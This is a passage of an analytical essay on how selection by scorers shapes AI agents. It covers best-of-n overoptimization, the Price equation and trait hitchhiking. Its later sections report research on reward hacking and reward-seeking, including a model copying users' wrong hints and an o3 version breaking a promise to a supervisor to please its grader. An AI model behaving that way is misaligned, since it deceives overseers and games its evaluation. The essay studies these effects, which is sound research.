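This is 78 per cent for ten colours and 98 per cent for a hundred.

A small example shows how the truth strategy loses. Suppose red means a 40 per cent chance of a territory worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of each of two kinds of territory worth nothing. Green always means a territory worth 6. The most likely territory behind red is the one worth 10, so an animal using the truth strategy chooses red and gets 4 on average, while its rival chooses green and gets 6.

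But the animal in this example does badly because it ignores everything except the most likely possibility. If it had considered all three and their probabilities, it would have chosen green too, and still had an accurate picture of the world. So the theorem seems to be at least partly about the harm of ignoring less likely possibilities. The theorem also depends on choosing the payoffs at random, although food, water and danger are not distributed at random in nature.

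Other critics have focused on how little the animals in the model have to do. The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that the result holds only for animals that respond to a single cue, and that when an animal has to combine what it sees with what it remembers and infers, the best way to find what is useful is to work out the facts first. Berke and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, simulated the evolution of perception with different numbers of independent goals. A stick might be useful as firewood one day and as a weapon another, but it looks the same both days. As the number of goals increased, the difference between perceiving usefulness and truth disappeared.

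I find the critics more convincing about animals with varied lives, but their arguments don't refute Hoffman's point about anything that selects for a single payoff, as an agent's scorer often does.

### Selecting for publications

Science has many goals, but universities often judge scientists on how much they publish. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) opens by quoting Campbell's law, then uses a simulation to show that judging scientists this way can damage science even if nobody deliberately changes their behavior in response. In most of Campbell's own examples, people saw what the indicator rewarded and changed what they did.

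The model has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100. Effort reduces mistakes but slows down the work. A laboratory's chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and its chance of starting a new study in any round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. All the laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes the false positive rate 5 per cent. They get credit for publishing positive results and nothing for negative ones.

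In each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most credit, with small random changes to its methods. The copying represents students of successful scientists setting up their own laboratories and working the way they were taught.

The formulas show what selection can act on. The table gives the expected results for one laboratory over 100 rounds at three levels of effort, with power fixed at 0.8.

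| | Effort 75 | Effort 10 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 80 | 100 |
| Real effects reported | 5 | 6.4 | 8 |
| False effects reported | 2.8 | 19.2 | 60 |
| Share of reports that are false | 36% | 75% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It even reports more real effects, because it completes more studies, but a reader would have trouble finding them among the false ones.

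When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, it fell to its minimum and most published results were false. When they fixed effort and let power evolve instead, power rose, but so did the false positive rate, because a laboratory that reports an effect every time never misses a real one. They also added replication, in which laboratories repeat each other's studies and lose credit if their own results fail to replicate. This slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories always escaped being checked, and they were copied because they had the most credit.

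The result depends on assuming that careful work is slower and that negative results are worth nothing. Both are roughly true of many fields, but real scientists also care about being right, which the model leaves out. Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from actual research fits the model only loosely. The model predicts that methods will get worse, but they collected reviews of statistical power in the behavioural sciences over six decades and found that power had stayed equally low, with an average 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect.

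Still, the simulation meets all three of Campbell's conditions and reliably produces falsehoods, a case he left out. The journals' preference for positive results was a reasonable stand-in for discovery when the laboratories were careful, but selection then filled the population with laboratories for which that preference was a bad stand-in.

### The history of an agent's scorer

Agents often use a second model to rate their answers. That model usually learned to do so from people's judgements of earlier answers, which are its history of correction. If Campbell is right, its ratings should be good where those judgements were correct and covered similar answers, and we have no particular reason to trust its ratings elsewhere.

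Suppose such a scorer was trained on thousands of counting problems in which the two numbers had no common factor, like 4 and 9. The rule "subtract the multiples of a × b" gave the right answer each time, so it was never marked wrong. For a problem with 6 and 15, the scorer will probably accept the wrong answer, 221. Training it on another thousand problems of the original kind would not help, and might make it more confident. One correctly marked problem with 6 and 15 would help more.

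The human judgements are also stand-ins for the truth. If the judges tended to prefer longer answers, or couldn't follow the mathematics and went by how confident an answer sounded, the scorer will have learned the same preferences. As in Campbell's point about radar, if the scorer rates long answers highly on every subject, a high rating for a long answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the scorer's preference for length could explain it.

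There is even less reason to trust a majority vote among the model's answers as a stand-in for the truth. Pretraining corrected the model for failing to predict text, not for errors such as miscounting, so a vote should do worst where people commonly write down the same mistake.

An agent that learns also changes which answers its scorer has to judge. Each round makes high-scoring answers more common, and some of them score highly because they are unlike anything that people corrected. This is a case of Campbell's law in which nobody is trying to game the measure, and Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories suggests that nobody has to. Even a scorer that was accurate on the model's original answers can become inaccurate on the answers that its scores helped to produce. The speed of this change depends partly on how many samples the agent chooses among, since more samples give it more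 chances to find an answer that the scorer overrates.

According to the theory, errors build up only when the scorer consistently favors the same kind of wrong answer and the model produces that answer often enough for it to be chosen. If the scorer fails in a different way each time, selection won't favor any particular mistake. A scorer can also succeed on unfamiliar cases. One trained on 4 and 9 will do perfectly well on 5 and 7, because the same rule applies.

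An engineer could test whether the scorer's history matters by sorting the agent's questions into those that resemble the scorer's training examples and those that don't. The engineer would then check a sample of the top-scoring answers in each group against something other than the scorer, such as the output of a program that does the counting. If Campbell is right, answers to the unfamiliar questions should be wrong more often, and they should tend to be wrong in the same way. If the two groups were equally accurate, knowing where the scorer came from would not improve the forecast.

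## Selection in a single round: choosing the best of many samples

The more samples an agent scores, the greater the chance that one of them has an inflated score. This effect is simplest to study in best-of-n, because the agent keeps nothing after it returns the winner. The winner's high score comes partly from the quality of the answer and partly from the scorer overrating it. We can calculate how much each contributes if we know how the scorer's errors are distributed.

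### Quality and error in the winner

Write an answer's score as its true quality plus the scorer's error:

S = Q + E

Suppose Q and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero, so that zero stands for an average answer. Their variances are σ_Q² and σ_E². The score then follows a normal distribution with variance σ_Q² + σ_E². Let m(n) be the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The winner's expected score is

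m(n) × √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

Quality accounts for the same share of this score as it does of the variance, σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²), a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also derive. Multiplying the two gives

expected quality of the winner = m(n) × σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

expected error of the winner = m(n) × σ_E² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If both variances are 1 and the agent takes 100 samples, the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Half of that is quality and half is error, so the winner is about 1.77 standard deviations better than an average answer, and its score is too high by the same amount. With a perfect scorer, the agent would need only 16 samples to find an answer about as good.

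*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth. Machine learning researchers usually call the problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as the goal. Goodhart's law is close to Campbell's law, and Gao and colleagues credit a 1969 article by Campbell with some of the key ideas.

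In this simple case, quality and error both rise as n increases. The measure becomes less trustworthy but remains useful, because more samples always give the user a better answer on average. Real scorers are often worse than this.

### The rise and fall of true quality

To see what happens to true quality, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and having people judge them would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the ratings of one large reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) as the truth. They used this model to label which answer in a pair was better, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and used the smaller models to select the best of n answers.

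They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual output. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for ten samples, 1.9 for a hundred and 2.4 for a thousand. The gain in true reward over a single sample followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the scorer. True reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the scorer's own ratings keep going up. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

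True reward can fall slowly, because d grows slowly with n. If true reward peaked at 100 samples, then under the formula the whole gain would disappear at about 5 million samples. Larger scorers and more training data led to better results, while scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The calculation with independent normal errors can't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues think it happens mainly because selection finds answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. We would expect this from Campbell's account of vicarious selectors, but we can also ask which assumption about the errors must be dropped.

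### Heavy tails

The errors may sometimes be enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, as with the returns on financial investments. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that accepts only answers scoring above some threshold, and work out what happens as the threshold rises without limit. Suppose error and quality are independent. If the errors have a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the accepted answers end up no better than average. If the errors have a very light tail, like that of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted answers keeps rising.

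The difference comes from the most likely explanation of a very high score. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and an answer scores 10. If errors follow the same distribution, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly large values are more probable than one very large one. If errors instead follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, an answer of average quality with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as 5 of each. Selecting for high scores then favors large errors rather than higher quality.

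Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. When one model scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores were close to normally distributed. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only slightly higher scores, on text the chat model would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues infer that the reward models' errors probably have light tails too, although better search methods might find worse inputs.

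### Errors that depend on quality

If tails are usually light, independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues also suspect that it is the reason for the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. A scorer might overrate bad answers because they sound confident and underrate good ones because they include qualifications. Error and quality are then negatively related. If both are still normal, the expected quality of the winner is

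m(n) × (σ_Q² + c) / σ_S

where c is the covariance of error and quality and σ_S is the standard deviation of the score. The table gives some results when quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of error | Correlation with quality | Winner's quality, n = 10 | Winner's quality, n = 100 | Winner's quality, n = 1,000 | Winner's error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 1.77 |
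| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 4.49 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.40 | 4.35 |

In the last row, the winner is worse than an average answer, and more samples make it worse still. An engineer would probably notice such a scorer, because its ratings go down as quality goes up. A scorer that is reliable for most answers but unreliable for a few is harder to detect.

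Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a scorer makes no errors on answers more than one standard deviation from average. For the mediocre answers in between, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors have light tails, but strong enough selection still returns an average answer. A score of 6 could come from an exceptional answer, which turns up about once in a billion samples, but it is more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error.

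### Mistakes among the highest scores

Khalaf and colleagues tested how much damage a few misjudged answers can do. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and gave each a score equal to its true reward, except among the top scorers, where higher scores meant lower true reward. As the number of samples, n, grew, the true reward of the highest-scoring response rose and then collapsed. Even when they reversed only the top 5 per cent, a method that chose less greedily did about 10 per cent better than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. This small group matters because, with 50 samples, the highest-scoring response comes from the top 5 per cent about 92 per cent of the time.

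They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, using a larger reward model as the source of the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the labels had random errors. Some of the small models produced the same rise and fall. When a small model conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true reward can switch between rising and falling at most once as n increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the score, plus those in the top 0.001 per cent. The best of ten samples is then good about 90 per cent of the time, the best of a thousand about 1 per cent of the time, and the best of a million almost always. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most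 once as the score increases, as in the experiment with the reversed scores.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss mistakes among the top scores, because it averages over the model's usual answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this precise. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over those usual answers, and let C measure how rare good answers are. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of an ideal agent by at most about

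C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

once n is large enough, ignoring constant factors. The first part shrinks as more samples make a good answer more likely to be among them. The second part grows, because more samples also reach the answers that the scorer misjudges. For example, a scorer might be exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, a bad one to which it gives the top score. If its error there is 1, its mean squared error is 0.0001, which looks excellent. But 10,000 samples will include at least one such answer 63 per cent of the time, and it will win.

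Best-of-n can still be about as good as any method if the agent picks the right n and no answer is much more common in the ideal agent's output than in the model's own. Huang and colleagues call this condition uniform coverage. Questions with a right answer often meet it. If a model is right a quarter of the time, discarding its wrong answers makes each right one four times as common, and a small multiple of four samples is enough. Without uniform coverage, the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), while the best methods keep it closer to ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

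Huang and colleagues also tried sampling from the high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. On grade-school mathematics questions, with 8,192 samples each, best-of-n lowered a model's accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single sample with their smallest scorer and raised it by 13.1 per cent with their largest. The alternative raised accuracy by 0.9 per cent with the smallest scorer and 12.4 per cent with the largest, so it prevented the loss and gave up little, if any, of the gain.

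### Right answers against wrong ones

When every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this to predict when more samples will start to reduce accuracy. The average scores of right and wrong answers matter most when there are few samples, but the spread matters more when there are many, because a wide spread produces more extreme scores. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers have the higher average score and wrong answers have the wider spread.

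If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, for correct and wrong answers respectively, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples, but at 1.3 it comes at about 260. An engineer would need to estimate these spreads quite accurately for a forecast of the crossover to be useful. The crossover requires only that scores spread more widely for wrong answers than for right ones, not that the errors have heavy tails.

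Yano and colleagues checked how often real scorers fit this description. They had six reward models score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They then tested a rule that stops sampling near the predicted crossover. With a scorer that often caused accuracy to fall, the rule gave better results than ordinary best-of-n on the affected problems and used far fewer samples.

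The agent has no answer key, so the stopping rule splits the scores into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as correct. This would fail on the question about multiples of 6 or 15 if the scorer had learned only from pairs like 4 and 9. The scorer would rate the wrong answer, 221, above the right answer, 199, on average, and accuracy would fall from the second sample onwards. The stopping rule would then treat the 221s as correct.

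### Matching selection to the scorer's data

The number of comparisons used to train the scorer can also guide the choice of n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward when quality is normally distributed and the scorer learned from M comparisons. The bound is proportional to the square root of ln M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly ln n − 1, so increasing n beyond some multiple of the number of relevant comparisons can't raise the bound.

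Extra comparisons raise the limit slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number, M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model. The relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a model's ratings as the truth, so neither experiment includes any gap between those ratings and what people want.

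Some researchers think cautious selection goes too far. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on grade-school mathematics, but argues that favouring familiar answers can exclude unusual ones that are better. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise treats the right amount of caution as dependent on both the distribution of scores and the scorer's accuracy. This seems right, since a heavy upper tail could contain excellent answers or large errors, and the scores alone may not show which.

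### Tests that wrong programs can pass

An agent that writes programs can do without a reward model by sampling programs until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the accuracy of this method has a ceiling whenever a wrong program can pass, even though it looks much safer than picking the program that a reward model rates highest.

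Suppose a model writes a correct program on 20 per cent of tries and a wrong program that passes the tests on another 5 per cent. Then 80 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. More tries make the agent more likely to find a program that passes, but the chance that this program is correct stays at 80 per cent. If a weaker model writes each kind of program on 5 per cent of tries, only half of its passing programs are correct, so it can't match a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on its first try, however many tries it gets.

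To see how often this happens, Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of programming tasks that each have a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. They ran the thorough tests on model-written programs that had passed the basic ones. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the basic tests contained no decimals. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the basic tests, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, however many attempts they made.

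The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, even though the odds that an accepted program is wrong stay the same for any one task. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a hard task once in 1,000 tries and a wrong one that passes once in 100. After 100 attempts, the agent will have accepted a correct program about 6 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 61 per cent.

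This means that continuing to try can do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if generating attempts was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. With little or no penalty, some models gained from many more attempts, so the right limit depends heavily on how much harm a hidden bug would do.

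The contest that Yano and colleagues describe helps to explain why tests work better than ratings on a single task. All programs that pass have the same score, so more sampling can't produce a wrong program that beats the correct ones, and accuracy levels off instead of falling. If the engineer adds a rating to choose among the programs that pass, the rating's errors affect the choice again.

### After the winner is chosen

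An engineer can estimate the error in a single round by having a second, unrelated scorer rate the winners. In the case with 100 samples and unit variances, the first scorer rates the winners at 3.55 on average. The second scorer wasn't used to choose them, so its errors should average out, and its ratings should average about 1.77. The difference between the two averages is the estimate of the first scorer's error. This works only if the two scorers make different mistakes. If both learned to give long answers higher scores, the second would overrate the same winners as the first.

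Best-of-n carries nothing from one round to the next, so the scorer's tendency to overrate the selected answers does not grow, however long the agent runs. Errors accumulate only if the agent keeps some of what it selects, so that the next round of samples starts from answers the scorer has already overrated.

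## Selection over many rounds: the Price equation and what it can forecast

An agent that keeps what it selects starts each round from the results of the previous one, as each generation of animals descends from the survivors of the last. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for tracking a trait through such a process. It splits any change in the trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains that Price, like Campbell, thought selection went far beyond biology. One of Price's examples is a shopper who picks the good apples out of a grocer's stock. The shopper's choices make the apples in the basket better on average than those in the shop. But if the shopper bruises the apples while sorting, their quality also falls, for a reason unrelated to those choices.

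### Deriving the equation

The same method works for a language model's outputs. Let pᵢ be the probability of output i before an update and pᵢ′ its probability afterwards. Let sᵢ be the amount of some trait in that output, for example 1 if it ends in the wrong answer 221 and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average is

T = Σ pᵢsᵢ

The update multiplies the probability of each output by a weight, wᵢ = pᵢ′/pᵢ, so an output with a weight of 2 has become twice as likely. The new probabilities must add up to 1, which means that the average weight is always 1:

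Σ pᵢwᵢ = Σ pᵢ′ = 1

The amount of the trait in an output could also change between rounds, so write sᵢ′ = sᵢ + Δsᵢ. The new average is

T′ = Σ pᵢ′sᵢ′ = Σ pᵢwᵢsᵢ + Σ pᵢwᵢΔsᵢ

Subtracting the old average gives

ΔT = (Σ pᵢwᵢsᵢ − Σ pᵢsᵢ) + Σ pᵢwᵢΔsᵢ

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Since the average weight is 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of weight and trait, and we get the Price equation:

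ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E(wΔs)

The first term, selection, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term, transmission, is the average change in the trait as it passes from one round to the next. For a trait of the text itself, transmission is zero, because a response that contains 221 will contain it whichever version of the model produces it. Transmission can be nonzero for written memory, because an agent that condenses its old notes may drop a warning or restate a guess as fact. The trait then changes even if the selection term is zero.

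The equation also covers traits that the criterion ignores. In the table, an agent has trained on its own majority vote about the multiples of 6 or 15, and the answer 221 has become more common. For each answer, the last column gives the share of runs that contain the word "clearly".

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Weight | Runs with "clearly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 80% |
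| 199 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 232 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 20% |

The update raised the share of all runs containing "clearly" from 57.5 to 65 per cent. The word became more common because it usually came with the winning answer, even though the vote compared only the final numbers.

### Traits that come along with the reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this effect hitchhiking. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred from 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

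The first experiment used a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread during training when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

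Soubki and colleagues' main experiment gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, arithmetic questions with four options. In five versions of the experiment, each prompt also included a hint, such as a user saying "My guess is B". The hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The model received a reward for a correct answer and nothing extra for agreeing with the user. Training lasted 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight responses to each question. They ran every version three times with different seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices.

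To measure how far the model followed hints, they gave it 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option with how often it did so when the hint suggested another. The score is 0 if changing the hint made no difference and 1 if the model always copied the hint. By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs at 50 per cent and in two of the three at each of 75 and 90 per cent. The score was close to 0 at 10 and 25 per cent, and without hints.

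The Price estimate came from responses sampled just before each update. Soubki and colleagues calculated how much more or less likely the update had made each response, took the covariance of that change with the trait, and summed the covariances over all updates. Averaged over the three runs, the total differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.016.

They also applied the method to traits inside a model. They tracked 15 internal features, which are automatically identified patterns of activity, in a larger Qwen model as it trained on grade-school mathematics. Training changed only the layers after the one they measured, so transmission was zero. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although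 the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlations therefore predicted the direction of change fairly well but its size poorly.

In the hint experiment, the reward was accurate. Copying hints scored well in training because the hints there were often right, and it became a serious fault only on test questions with wrong hints. Likewise, the rule about subtracting the multiples of a × b is correct on many of the questions an agent might practise on. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for unwanted traits, but this works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

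### Chance hints and divided runs

In the 25 per cent version, the hint was equally likely to be any of the four options, so it contained no information about which was correct. A model that can't do the arithmetic earns more by copying the hint than by guessing if the hint is correct more than 25 per cent of the time, and less if it is correct less often than that. The table compares copying the hint with choosing at random among the other three options.

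| Correct hints in training | Score for copying | Score for choosing another option | Runs that ended up copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | 2 of 3 |

This comparison correctly predicts where copying can spread, but not in which runs it does, probably because the model was learning to copy and to do arithmetic at the same time. Without hints, it learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly, which beats copying even when the hints are right 90 per cent of the time. Copying is therefore associated with higher rewards while the model is bad at arithmetic and with lower rewards once it is good. If arithmetic improves first, copying should die out. If copying becomes nearly universal first, all eight responses to a question choose the same option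 and earn the same reward, and in this experiment the model did not learn from questions on which all the rewards were equal. A run in which the hints are right 50 per cent of the time could then remain stuck with about half the reward it might have earned.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, shows the same kind of split in a simpler setting. The simulated model has three possible actions, two of which earn the same high reward. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the push towards an action depends on how much better than average it is and on how often the model takes it. If the model takes action A 20 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, A gets twice the push although the two are equally good. Whichever is more common at the start ends up dominating. If they start out equal, the first few random samples can determine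 which one dominates, and runs that began identically end at opposite extremes.

An important limit of the simulation is that if the updates use exact averages instead of samples, and one action earns more than all the others, that action always wins eventually. In Geodesic's example, a model can do 80 per cent of its tasks properly but can cheat on all of them. If it rarely cheats at first, it learns to do the tasks properly and then, with enough training, learns to cheat.

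Forecasting is difficult when runs at the same setting end differently. The average of the three runs at 75 per cent describes none of them, since two copied nearly everything and one did not. An engineer could instead forecast the chance that copying takes over, but three runs are far too few to estimate it. Copying took over in two of the three, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 per cent.

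### Varied training and reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues propose a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare arguments that have mostly been verbal. Training may make reward-seeking more common, for example. A reward-seeking model considers what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) is likely to approve of, and acts on that. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that this habit is more likely to emerge when training is more varied, because the habit can help with many different tasks.

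If a model spends 100 updates on a single task, it gets 100 updates of practice at both a trick for that task and the general habit of asking what the grader wants. If the same 100 updates are divided evenly among ten tasks, the model gets only ten updates of practice at each trick, but still gets 100 at the habit. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which even a very rare habit of reward-seeking can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average and carries over from task to task at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as treating every attempt as either reward-seeking or not.

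*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that reward-seeking does grow. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward from its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what each learned the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

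They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between other authorities hardly changed.

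This shows a trait growing under selection, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about varied training. Testing that would require training the same model on a varied set of tasks and on a narrow one, with equal computation, and comparing the results. The growth may also be specific to o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its starting point and its training, and either could explain the result. Chance could too, if training runs diverge as they did in the hint experiment.

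### The charge of tautology

A selection theory based on the Price equation can fit both results, but it could have fit any others as well. Reward-seeking grew in o3, which implies that it covaried with the weights there, and it did not grow in Olmo 3, which implies that it did not covary with them there. This is a mathematical version of the old complaint, which Cziko tried to answer on Campbell's behalf, that selection theories are true by definition.

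Biologists have argued about the equation on the same grounds. Frank (2012) quotes Nowak and Highfield, who in 2011 called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". In *Reconsidering the logical structure of the theory of natural selection*, Hunt accepts a similar criticism of natural selection as biologists usually describe it. Hunt's proposed way to avoid the circularity requires admitting that the theory can't yet predict as a mature science should.

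Others accept that the equation can't be false but deny that this makes it useless. *The Value of Price* compares it to Galileo's description of how bodies move, which gave later physicists something to explain but did not itself explain the motion. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms describe causes only if we add causal assumptions. Every application also raises an empirical question. A blog post, *tautology 6 a resolution*, points out that a trait in a real population might be under selection, drifting at random or hitchhiking on another trait, and that we can't tell which from a definition.

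I think the charge is correct about the equation but doesn't refute its use. Savings equal income minus spending by definition, and people can still plan with that formula if they first estimate next month's spending. Soubki and colleagues take much the same view and call the equation an "accounting mechanism". They can't calculate the weights for an update until they have the updated model, and by then the trait has changed. Their experiment therefore couldn't have shown that the theory was wrong. The match, within 0.016, shows that their samples were large enough to estimate the covariance.

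### What a forecast needs

To forecast a trait, an engineer must estimate the terms of the equation before the update happens. This takes a rule that turns scores into weights. One simple rule is that the weight rises in proportion to the score:

w = 1 + η(r − r̄)

Here r is an output's score, r̄ is the average score and η is the strength of the update. The selection term then becomes η × Cov(r, s), which the engineer can calculate from the current model's outputs and their scores. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, this equals

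ηT(1 − T)d

where d is the average score of outputs with the trait minus that of outputs without it. The factor T(1 − T) means that the trait changes slowly when it is very rare or nearly universal.

That gives a forecast for one round. Forecasting many rounds also requires an assumption, called a closure, about how the trait's advantage changes. The simplest closure is that the advantage stays the same. In the next table, we assume that each round multiplies the odds of an output having the trait by 1.5, and that transmission is perfect.

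| Share at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 7% | 37% | 97% |
| 10% | 46% | 86% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

Under this closure, any trait that is present at all eventually takes over, and its starting share affects only how long that takes. The starting share can determine the outcome if the advantage depends on the trait's current share, as in a majority vote, which favours an answer only when it is already the most common one. The starting share also matters if the agent stops after a few rounds or if chance removes a rare trait early.

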